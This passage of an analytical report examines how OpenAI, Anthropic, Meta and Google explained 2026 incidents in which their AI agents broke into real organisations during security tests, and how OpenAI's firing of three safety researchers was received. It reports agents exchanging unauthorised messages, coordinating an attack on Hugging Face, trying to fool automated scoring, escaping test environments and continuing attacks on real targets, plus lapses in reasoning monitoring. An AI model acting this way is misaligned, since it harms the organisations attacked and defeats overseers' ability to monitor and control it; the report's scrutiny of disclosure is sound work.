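| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
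| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links this activity to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives more details at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

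OpenAI deserves some credit for this speed, but it probably couldn't have kept the incident secret for long. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The quick disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a failure that nobody else could trace.

In its first post, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had carried out the attack and that it had reduced their safeguards for the test. But the post's title, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, makes it sound as if the two companies were responding to someone else's attack. The post thanked Hugging Face but did not apologise, and it encouraged other security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models.

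Some readers thought this announcement was advertising. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That is a fair description of the tone, though a promotional account can still be true. Others mainly wanted more information. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

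Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained instead that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. The article disclosed that its writer's fiancé worked at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Hugging Face's statements changed within days. OpenAI's post ended with a quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who was grateful for the collaboration and said that no single company could solve AI safety by working in secret. On 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue said he had met OpenAI's executives and asked for remedies including $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and the release of details about the attack.

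Neither statement came from a neutral observer. Hugging Face had been harmed, but it was also working with OpenAI and had been given special access to OpenAI's models for security work. Its thanks appeared in OpenAI's own press release, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI responded well.

Hugging Face gave third parties more information on 28 July, when it published a technical timeline that Willison (2026), a software developer who kept a running log of these incidents, called extremely detailed. The timeline gave readers a second account, based on records that OpenAI did not control. By September, Hugging Face had also posted a joking note on its website that told AI agents there was "no need to hack us" and directed them to a public hacking benchmark.

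### What OpenAI admitted in August

OpenAI disclosed at Black Hat that its agents had breached OpenAI's own systems before they reached Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI published its full account, which differed a good deal from the first one, in a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

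| Subject | 21 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warnings | Not mentioned | Staff had seen signs of trouble since late May |
| Models responsible | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | Mainly the unreleased model, with a smaller part for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Cooperation between agents | Not mentioned | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate had exchanged messages and divided up the work |
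| Safeguards | The tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" | OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning to these tests |

The earlier warnings matter most for deciding how much to blame OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the same kind of hacking test that later led to the attack. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. It made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

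OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response in early July didn't know the agents had been leaving messages for one another. This is believable in a large company. But the staff who investigated the June alert had noticed the messages, so the information failed to reach those leaders, and a company is responsible for that too.

OpenAI worded its main admission in two ways on the same day. It wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report only that they "could have". In Malle and colleagues' account, blame depends on both what someone should have done and what they could have done. Metz and Stone opened their news story with the admission and quoted the weaker "could have" wording.

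If the July account was misleading, that may be because OpenAI did not yet know that the agents had cooperated. It had known of its link to the attack for only a day, and it described its findings as preliminary. The phrase "highly isolated environment" is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's own staff had found agents in control of a service inside that environment sixteen days earlier.

In the August documents, OpenAI admitted that it already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, and calculated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This admission is especially credible because it makes OpenAI look bad, and it makes the crisis preventable in Coombs's terms. OpenAI also wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", and said that it had paused some training and put its largest planned training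 run on hold. Such a pause is a much greater sacrifice than an apology, although outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how long it lasted and what it covered.

The technical report also excuses the incident as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. The other incidents in Willison's log make this harder to accept. In September a group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx and Thomas Larsen reported that OpenAI agents had used public wikis to swap messages and, in May, had attacked RubyGems, a service for distributing software. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, looked for similar activity on its own sites and found some. These cases weren't all as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, but they suggest that agents were leaving their assigned tasks in more than one kind of test.

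Many readers probably saw little of this detail. Avcioglu (2026), writing for a news agency, led with OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot". OpenAI said the warning was for itself and for the world, and that other developers' models would soon be as capable. That prediction may well be true, but it draws attention away from the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June and towards a danger that everybody shares.

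### The outside investigation

The second report on 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), described what three outsiders learned from six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked on the investigation as a METR contractor. None of the three took payment from OpenAI.

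Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway. The investigators also concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's July post had said they were after the test's answers. OpenAI let the investigators publish these conclusions even though they were embarrassing and went beyond its own first explanation, which is a good sign for the investigators' independence.

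Wijk and colleagues said the exercise set an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. They were grateful for the staff's time and for access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

The main criticism was that OpenAI had decided what the outside investigators could investigate. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI first invited them for two days from 29 July and then asked them back twice. They could read the agents' logs only at OpenAI's offices. Cotra said their view of the incident changed a lot over the six days, and that they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. The investigation probably ended too soon, since its central findings were still changing that day.

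The investigation formally covered 26 June to 13 July but concentrated on the week of the attack. It left out the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI investigated the problem and planned to fix it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the takeover was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging the incident's severity and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. His criticism is more credible because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the investigators.

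These limits also mean that the investigation mainly addresses whether the incident occurred. It did not cover the warnings in May, which matter for blame, or OpenAI's conduct afterwards. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims, so anyone who accepts OpenAI's account of who knew what in May and June is relying on OpenAI's word.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues stated at the top of their report that no redaction had removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. This safeguard is sensible because they could have withheld the statement if OpenAI had cut too much. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, so OpenAI probably influenced the wording more than the findings.

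Another weakness, unrelated to OpenAI's terms, was that the investigators used AI models to read the transcripts because they were so long. Wijk said these models were "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. With more time, people could have checked more of the transcripts themselves.

Some critics objected to letting developers decide what to disclose about their own incidents. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, said that reporting such incidents was still voluntary and should be mandatory.

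OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publishing their report, and that it would use what it learned to improve future investigations. It also called the collaboration an important precedent for the industry.

The praise and the criticism are compatible, because OpenAI gave outsiders more access than it had to but less than they needed. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires steps such as running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. METR also sees a use for narrower investigations that give the public basic facts quickly. The six-day visit fits that description well, as long as nobody treats it as a thorough investigation.

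Wijk and colleagues also had an incentive to be polite. They write in a footnote to their report, quoted by The Indian Express, that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". Investigators who need a company's cooperation for future work can still report the facts accurately, but their praise for the company deserves slightly less weight.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

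OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the check on 23 July, found three break-ins the next day and reported them publicly on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained that its Claude models had been doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into an imaginary company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. They had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, and the models attacked real organisations.

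The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so it could perhaps have kept them quiet. This makes its disclosure better evidence of openness than OpenAI's, which followed the victim's own announcement. On the other hand, Anthropic could expect three smaller incidents to look mild next to its competitor's, and it drew the comparison itself. It listed four differences from the OpenAI case:

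- Anthropic had found the incidents through its own review.
- Its models had used an open internet connection and had not broken out.
- The incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of "alignment", meaning that the models had mostly not acted against their developer's intentions.
- Its most recent model had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

Two of these did not last. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, described an operational security failure and two alignment problems. On 9 September, Anthropic went further in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It said its models had been reckless and had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims in July about Claude's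 beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic re-ran its models from various points in the transcripts. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems had installed it. In the re-runs, it still took offensive actions when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The re-runs also undermined the fourth difference. The recent model that had stopped by itself in the July account kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so it may have stopped by luck the first time.

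The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and staff found it while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

The facts in the July post and in OpenAI's first post held up much better than the explanations. A developer that publishes within days can usually say which systems its models entered, but it has had little time to work out why, and it tends to give the explanation most favorable to itself. Third parties would do well to believe the facts in such an account sooner than the explanation.

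Anthropic still deserves credit for correcting a flattering claim. The correction wasn't entirely selfless, because METR was about to examine the same transcripts and might have reached the same conclusion. Anthropic had agreed to let METR investigate for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and had given it access to transcripts from outside the incident period. It also allowed its employees to share confidential information. These terms were much better than OpenAI's, which allowed only six days. METR's November report about Anthropic's research is separate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

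Outsiders gave Anthropic little credit for its careful distinctions. The July post said that Claude had never deliberately tried to escape its test environment, but Chan (2026) covered the story under a headline that said the opposite, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* said the incidents raised questions about liability and disclosure standards, and noted that Anthropic published before it had managed to contact one of the victims.

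Others suspected a publicity stunt, as they had with OpenAI. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta paraphrased Anthropic's message as a boast that it was better than OpenAI because it had three victims. This seems unfair, since Anthropic called the model's behaviour less than ideal, but Anthropic did make itself easier to mock by listing its advantages over a competitor in the disclosure. TechSpot called the August post both a "mea culpa" and "corpo-speak".

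### Meta and Google confirm what others had found

Meta's incident became public on 5 August, when the technology publication The Information reported it. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Meta's confirmation that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had let one of Meta's models reach the internet. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. Irregular said the problem was exactly the one Anthropic had disclosed.

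Meta's explanation was probably accurate, but Meta was also clearly using a contractor, Irregular, to spread the blame. Its statement named Irregular first and did not discuss what Meta should have checked. Anthropic had mentioned the same contractor, but then said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement very brief and vague. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta's chief executive that "misconfigurations" were unacceptable when the stakes were so high. She asked for a time-stamped timeline, complete transcripts, and the criteria for running a model with reduced safeguards. She also said she appreciated Meta sharing its preliminary findings, which the company had confirmed after a news report.

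Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, was more concerned with the companies' monitoring than with their statements. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), she said she was taken aback by how long Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken to notice what their models were doing.

Google stayed silent the longest. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, during another Irregular exercise, and that Irregular told Google in late July. Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about the incidents in September. It then said that they had not warranted disclosure, because the model did no damage and stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's systems. Heather Adkins,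 a Google vice president, said that the model had "acted appropriately".

This is a justification, since Google accepted the facts and disputed the standard. The justification had some good points. In TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, Adkins said Google had made sure the three companies knew, and Google also told federal authorities. A model that stops is also clearly better than one that recognises a real target and carries on, as one of Anthropic's did.

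But Google also compared the break-ins to a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and sets the rules, whereas these three companies had invited nobody. Anthropic's re-runs are a reason to be careful about the other claim too, since a model that stopped once may not stop the next time. Outsiders could not test this because Google declined to say which version of Gemini was involved.

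A stronger argument against Google's view that a harmless incident can stay private is that one company's disclosure can lead others to find or report more incidents. Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI had published its account, and Irregular alerted Google only after the Hugging Face attack became known. If OpenAI had kept quiet until a journalist called, several organisations might still not know that an AI model had been inside their systems.

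According to Rediff, industry observers rejected Google's description and called the break-ins a serious failure of containment. TechSpot also wrote in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that Google had "kept it quiet for months", though Google had known for about seven weeks.

| Developer | How the public found out | Time the company had known | Its explanation |
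|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own post, after the victim had reported the attack | 1 day | At first, very capable models; later also missed warnings and missing safeguards |
| Anthropic | Its own post | 6 days | At first, mainly a faulty test; later also its models' bias and recklessness |
| Meta | A news report, which it confirmed | Probably one or two weeks | A contractor's mistake |
| Google | A newspaper's questions | About seven weeks | The model stopped and did no damage |

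### Why the reactions can't be compared directly

The four companies in the table were responding to different failures, so comparing their receptions doesn't isolate the effect of their responses. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated for days to attack a company's main systems, while Gemini guessed some passwords and found others online. If OpenAI attracted more criticism than Google, the severity of the attack would be enough to explain it, however well or badly each company responded.

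The order of the incidents also affected how people received them. OpenAI's was the first of its kind, and people treated it as a historic event. When Meta confirmed its own, Willison wrote "Stop me if you've heard this one before", and Osmonbekov's headline described Meta as the third major developer to make such an admission. Later companies could benefit from the public's boredom, or suffer because the failure looked like a pattern they should have prevented.

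The companies also chose responses that suited their circumstances. OpenAI's victim had already gone public, while Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed anything. Google could plausibly call its incident harmless, and might have written a very different statement if its model had stolen a database.

No one measured the reactions consistently. The evidence consists of headlines and quotations, mostly from security experts, analysts and politicians whom journalists chose to call. None of these reports compares what customers or the public thought of each company before and after its statement. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models in general. If he is right, one developer's failure also affected how people judged the others, and the four cases aren't independent.

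Disclosure also changes what critics can say. Metz and Stone could report that OpenAI had missed warnings in May because OpenAI published the dates. Critics of the six-day investigation knew its limits because the investigators listed them. Google's critics had much less information and mostly complained about the silence. OpenAI drew more critical articles partly because it gave critics more to criticise, so a count of those articles could easily make its handling of its incident look worse than Google's.

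## How AI developers' disputes with dismissed staff and outside critics were received

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Five weeks after they published their report, OpenAI fired him. It also fired Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, another safety researcher. The three said OpenAI had punished them for their safety work, and OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Both sides have argued their case in public, but most of the evidence that would show who is right remains private.

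### How the dismissals came about

The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Hindustan Times also published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The background is an argument about whether people will still be able to follow AI models' reasoning. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had co-led a 2025 paper that urged developers to preserve this written reasoning. In summer 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less.

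Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni sent a link to it to an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed this second proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

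On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff called in several employees, including the three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. On the phones they saw that some of the researchers had talked to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with messages set to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, gives the date as 1 October. Greenblatt and the three all deny leaking.

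OpenAI therefore had a reason to investigate other than punishing dissent. But the leak was about the kind of design the three had been arguing against, so even an honest investigator would have suspected them early. This makes it hard to separate the suspicion against them from their advocacy.

OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of public criticism from them. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes an earlier post in which Korbak was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. That counts a little in OpenAI's favour. However, a company can tolerate a critical post more easily than regular contact between its staff and outside investigators, and Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI objected to the contact.

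### What each side said

OpenAI first commented without naming anyone. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes a spokesperson saying three people had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each posted their own account of events on X. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reprinted in full. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, adds claims from both sides.

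| Question | OpenAI's answer | The three researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | They broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" | They had spoken up about safety or worked with outsiders, and the stated reasons were a pretext |
| Did they mishandle information? | Yes, more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company |
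| Could they talk to outsiders in this way? | OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal | The contact was part of their work, and board members and executives knew of it |
| What reasons did OpenAI give them? | It generally keeps employment matters private | Nothing in writing, and few details |
| Can other staff still speak up? | Yes, and debates are often "highly critical" | Colleagues are afraid to |

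Some of these answers don't address each other. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator that ran the investigation with Greenblatt's help. He replied that talking to METR was his job. That fully answers OpenAI if it objected to the conversations, but it doesn't help much if OpenAI objected to the app. Korbak defended the app by telling the *Journal* that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They may well be, but they are a bad choice for someone who might later have to show what he told an outside investigator.

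OpenAI's research leaders also implied a serious accusation in their statement. They wrote that they would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes that staff make in good faith. Since they did not forgive these three, they presumably thought the three had acted in bad faith, but they gave the public no facts to support that.

### What the researchers conceded or explained

Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work, had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove it, and opened a sensitive email by mistake in September. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, citing a TechCrunch report, adds that she had needed the access for recruiting and opened the email in a phone app. She says she told the executive soon afterwards and shared the contents with nobody else.

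Wang's explanation covers one email, but she says the reason OpenAI gave her was repeated access. The repeated access could have been innocent, since a phone app that still shows somebody else's inbox will keep opening it. OpenAI's spokeswoman then told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself. If that is right, either somebody gave Wang the wrong reason or OpenAI's real complaint was about what happened after she opened the email.

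Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three researchers' carefully worded claim that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". A company can tolerate for months something that its written policy forbids, so the three could have broken OpenAI's policies while working in the same way as everybody around them. In that case, neither side would be lying, though the dismissals might still be unfair.

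In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni says part of him hopes the firings came only from a badly run investigation, combined with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. That would make them a failure of competence rather than integrity, in the terms Kim and colleagues used for their tax accountant. He adds that it is hard not to become cynical when OpenAI has said nothing that makes sense to him.

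### What outsiders cannot check

Several facts that would help to settle the dispute are not public:

- which policies OpenAI says the three broke (it did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about this)
- what information they allegedly mishandled, and who received it
- what the deleted Signal messages contained, which nobody may be able to establish now
- who gave The Information its story
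- how often Wang opened the executive's email
- whether other employees used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs

The comparison with other employees might be the most useful. OpenAI's explanation would look very weak if half the research staff used disappearing messages with outsiders and it fired only its best-known internal critics, but much better if it had dismissed other people for the same thing.

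OpenAI said that it generally keeps employment matters private and that arguing in public would not resolve anything. Those are sensible reasons for not giving newspapers the details, but not for withholding them from the three themselves, who say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them directly and predicted that it wouldn't. If its findings were solid, OpenAI could easily have sent a letter setting out the dates and documents, although its lawyers may have worried about a lawsuit. The three could help by publicly agreeing to let OpenAI release everything it had found about them, because privacy would then explain far less of its silence.

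### Denial, attack and injury

OpenAI's statements contain most of the responses that the experiments tested.

| What OpenAI said | Kind of response |
|---|---|
| The dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" | Denial |
| The three broke clear policies | Attack on the reporters, and also its stated reason for firing them |
| There was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described | Attack, with a suggestion that OpenAI was the one wronged |
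| It was "deeply sad about this outcome" | At most a very mild claim of injury |
| It had valued their work and their willingness to speak up | Praise |
| It "strongly" agreed with their recommendations | Agreement with its critics |

A reader looking for DARVO could find it in the first four rows, but any employer that fires people for misconduct and denies retaliation has to say something like the first two, whether or not it is telling the truth. OpenAI barely claimed to have been injured, and it never said that it had suffered more than the people it dismissed. Its statement also kept to conduct at work, unlike Brown & Williamson's 500-page dossier on Jeffrey Wigand. Wang wrote that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. If so, OpenAI behaved worse in private than in its public statement, but outsiders have only her word for it.

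The vagueness of the statement may have hurt the three more than its tone did. A "breach of trust" beyond what they had described could be almost anything, so readers can imagine something worse than a messaging app, and the three cannot rebut an unspecified charge. OpenAI's praise for the researchers' contributions doesn't help them much, because the company also questioned their trustworthiness, and in Barnes and colleagues' experiments doubts about honesty did far more damage than doubts about ability.

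The researchers' own statements fit the same categories. In them, the researchers deny leaking, accuse OpenAI of hiding its real reasons for dismissing them, and describe the harm it did to them.

OpenAI agreed with the three, though companies rarely endorse the demands of people they have just fired. The three had asked it to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, make sure that people can monitor its most advanced models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. But as thezvi pointed out, OpenAI would have expressed support for all of this whether or not it meant it. The letter also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That request would be harder to grant insincerely, because publishing such rules would take away some of OpenAI's freedom to decide afterwards that a conversation had broken them.

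### How lawmakers, staff, evaluators and the press reacted

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the first news report by saying, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers." At that point OpenAI had not identified the researchers, the outside organisation or the information. Casar had already criticised the company in September, when his office published letters telling OpenAI and Anthropic that their unwillingness to answer his questions about security incidents was "deeply concerning".

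On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

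The lawmakers had already partly answered these questions. They wrote that OpenAI had fired "apparent whistleblowers" for sharing information with an outside safety group. The three say that they shared nothing confidential and that OpenAI knew about their outside contacts. The lawmakers came close to accepting OpenAI's version of events by defending them as people who had passed information to outsiders. The researchers have a better claim to being called whistleblowers because they raised a danger with executives and a board member, which nobody seems to dispute.

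The lawmakers made a stronger point about OpenAI's treatment of internal warnings, which, unlike the dismissals, can be judged without knowing what was on anyone's phone. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar about the incident.

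Campaigners also took the researchers' side at once. Shaunna Thomas, who runs the political group Guardrails Alliance, said that when insiders sound the alarm, "history tells us to listen". Listening is sensible, but it is less clear from past cases whom to believe. For example, Martin Tripp raised concerns about Tesla's batteries, and a judge later ruled against him on several points.

Former OpenAI employees were among the harshest critics. Pamela Mishkin warned staff at every AI lab that their employer could fire them at any time and break its commitments about their research. thezvi noted that current employees said nothing in public. Korbak told the *Journal* that colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Their silence is consistent with his account, but they could also have stayed silent because they thought the dismissals were justified or knew as little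 as everyone else. Anonymous staff surveys from before and after 1 October would be much better evidence, if OpenAI has any.

METR declined to comment to NPR. It knew more than any other outsider about its communications with Korbak, so its opinion would have mattered. But it had hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected, and it hoped for further access to OpenAI. Anything it said would have looked like an attempt to defend its employee or protect its access. METR and Redwood Research, Greenblatt's former employer, told the *Journal* only that they took confidentiality seriously.

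News organisations mostly reported both accounts and pointed out how little OpenAI had explained. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no reason more specific than its need for a high degree of trust. After the *Journal* revealed the phone checks, several headlines attributed all three dismissals to the Signal chats, although OpenAI had said that Signal was not the only reason and Wang had said that she was dismissed over an email inbox. Readers who saw only those headlines would probably think the case was simpler than either side says it is.

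### The assessors OpenAI let in

In October the three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. It did not do so in the most obvious way. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let in four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

On 12 September, Altman had promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the November agreements are for short pilots in which evaluators cannot see the company's Slack and can talk only to some of its staff. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents and had used Hugging Face as its example. All three former employees called the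 terms a retreat from Altman's promise and said they would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

They are right that this is less than Altman promised, but it isn't good evidence that OpenAI fired them to limit outside access. Balesni himself recalls that outside auditors were already negotiating over small improvements to their access during his last week at the company, so OpenAI was apparently offering narrow terms before it had any dismissals to use as an excuse.

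Under one of the terms, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Wang had warned that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on. Asking managers to confirm what an auditor has learned from staff is unlikely to reassure a frightened employee.

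### Earlier disputes with staff

In May 2024 OpenAI responded very differently to a dispute with staff over its exit documents, which had included terms barring departing employees from criticising the company and a provision that threatened their equity. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers* quotes Altman as saying "This is on me". He said that the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it, but he largely gave up ignorance as an excuse by adding that he should have known.

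OpenAI also cancelled the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees. This mattered far more than the apology, because it left people free to criticise the company. Some lawmakers still wanted proof, and in August 2024 Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican senator, asked Altman for evidence that staff could raise concerns with federal regulators without penalty. His office told reporters it had already asked for OpenAI's employment agreements and not received them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). Whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the agreements were illegal. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to contact any government agency.

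Commentators also criticised the employees. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they offered few details. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a research centre at Northwestern University, accused them of worrying about a piece of paper instead of warning the public about the dangers of AI. This seems a little unfair, because if the agreements really did stop them from describing the dangers, a letter about the agreements was roughly what they could still write. But the critics were right that readers had no way to judge how serious the undisclosed concerns were.

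OpenAI admitted fault in 2024, when the objectionable terms were in writing, and denied it in 2026, when the evidence was private. This could be because the company admits only what others can prove, or because it was at fault in 2024 but not in 2026.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave a much more specific reason for a dismissal. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported that she called this "absolutely false", and listed her alongside a researcher who had resigned over advertising and an engineer worried about job losses.

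The campaign group Demand Progress reached its judgment within a day. In its press release, *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), the group treats Beiermeister's dismissal as part of the case for regulation and says that OpenAI fired her "after she warned" about ChatGPT. The order of events is correct, but readers will naturally take the wording to mean that she was fired because of the warning. Her warning could have been correct even if she did discriminate against a colleague. If she didn't, OpenAI damaged her reputation with a false accusation as well as firing her.

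A specific reason for a dismissal is easier to test than a vague one, but it does the person more harm if it is false, and testing it usually requires a court case. In June 2026, Devin Kim sued xAI, the AI developer founded by Elon Musk. Such a lawsuit could make public the kind of records that OpenAI has kept private in its disputes with Beiermeister and the three researchers.

### A newspaper and several nonprofits

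OpenAI has been more aggressive towards some of its outside critics. *The New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement and gave the court examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In a February 2024 filing, OpenAI said the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, meaning that they had used misleading prompts to obtain those examples. The newspaper's lawyers answered that it had only used the products to look for evidence of copying.

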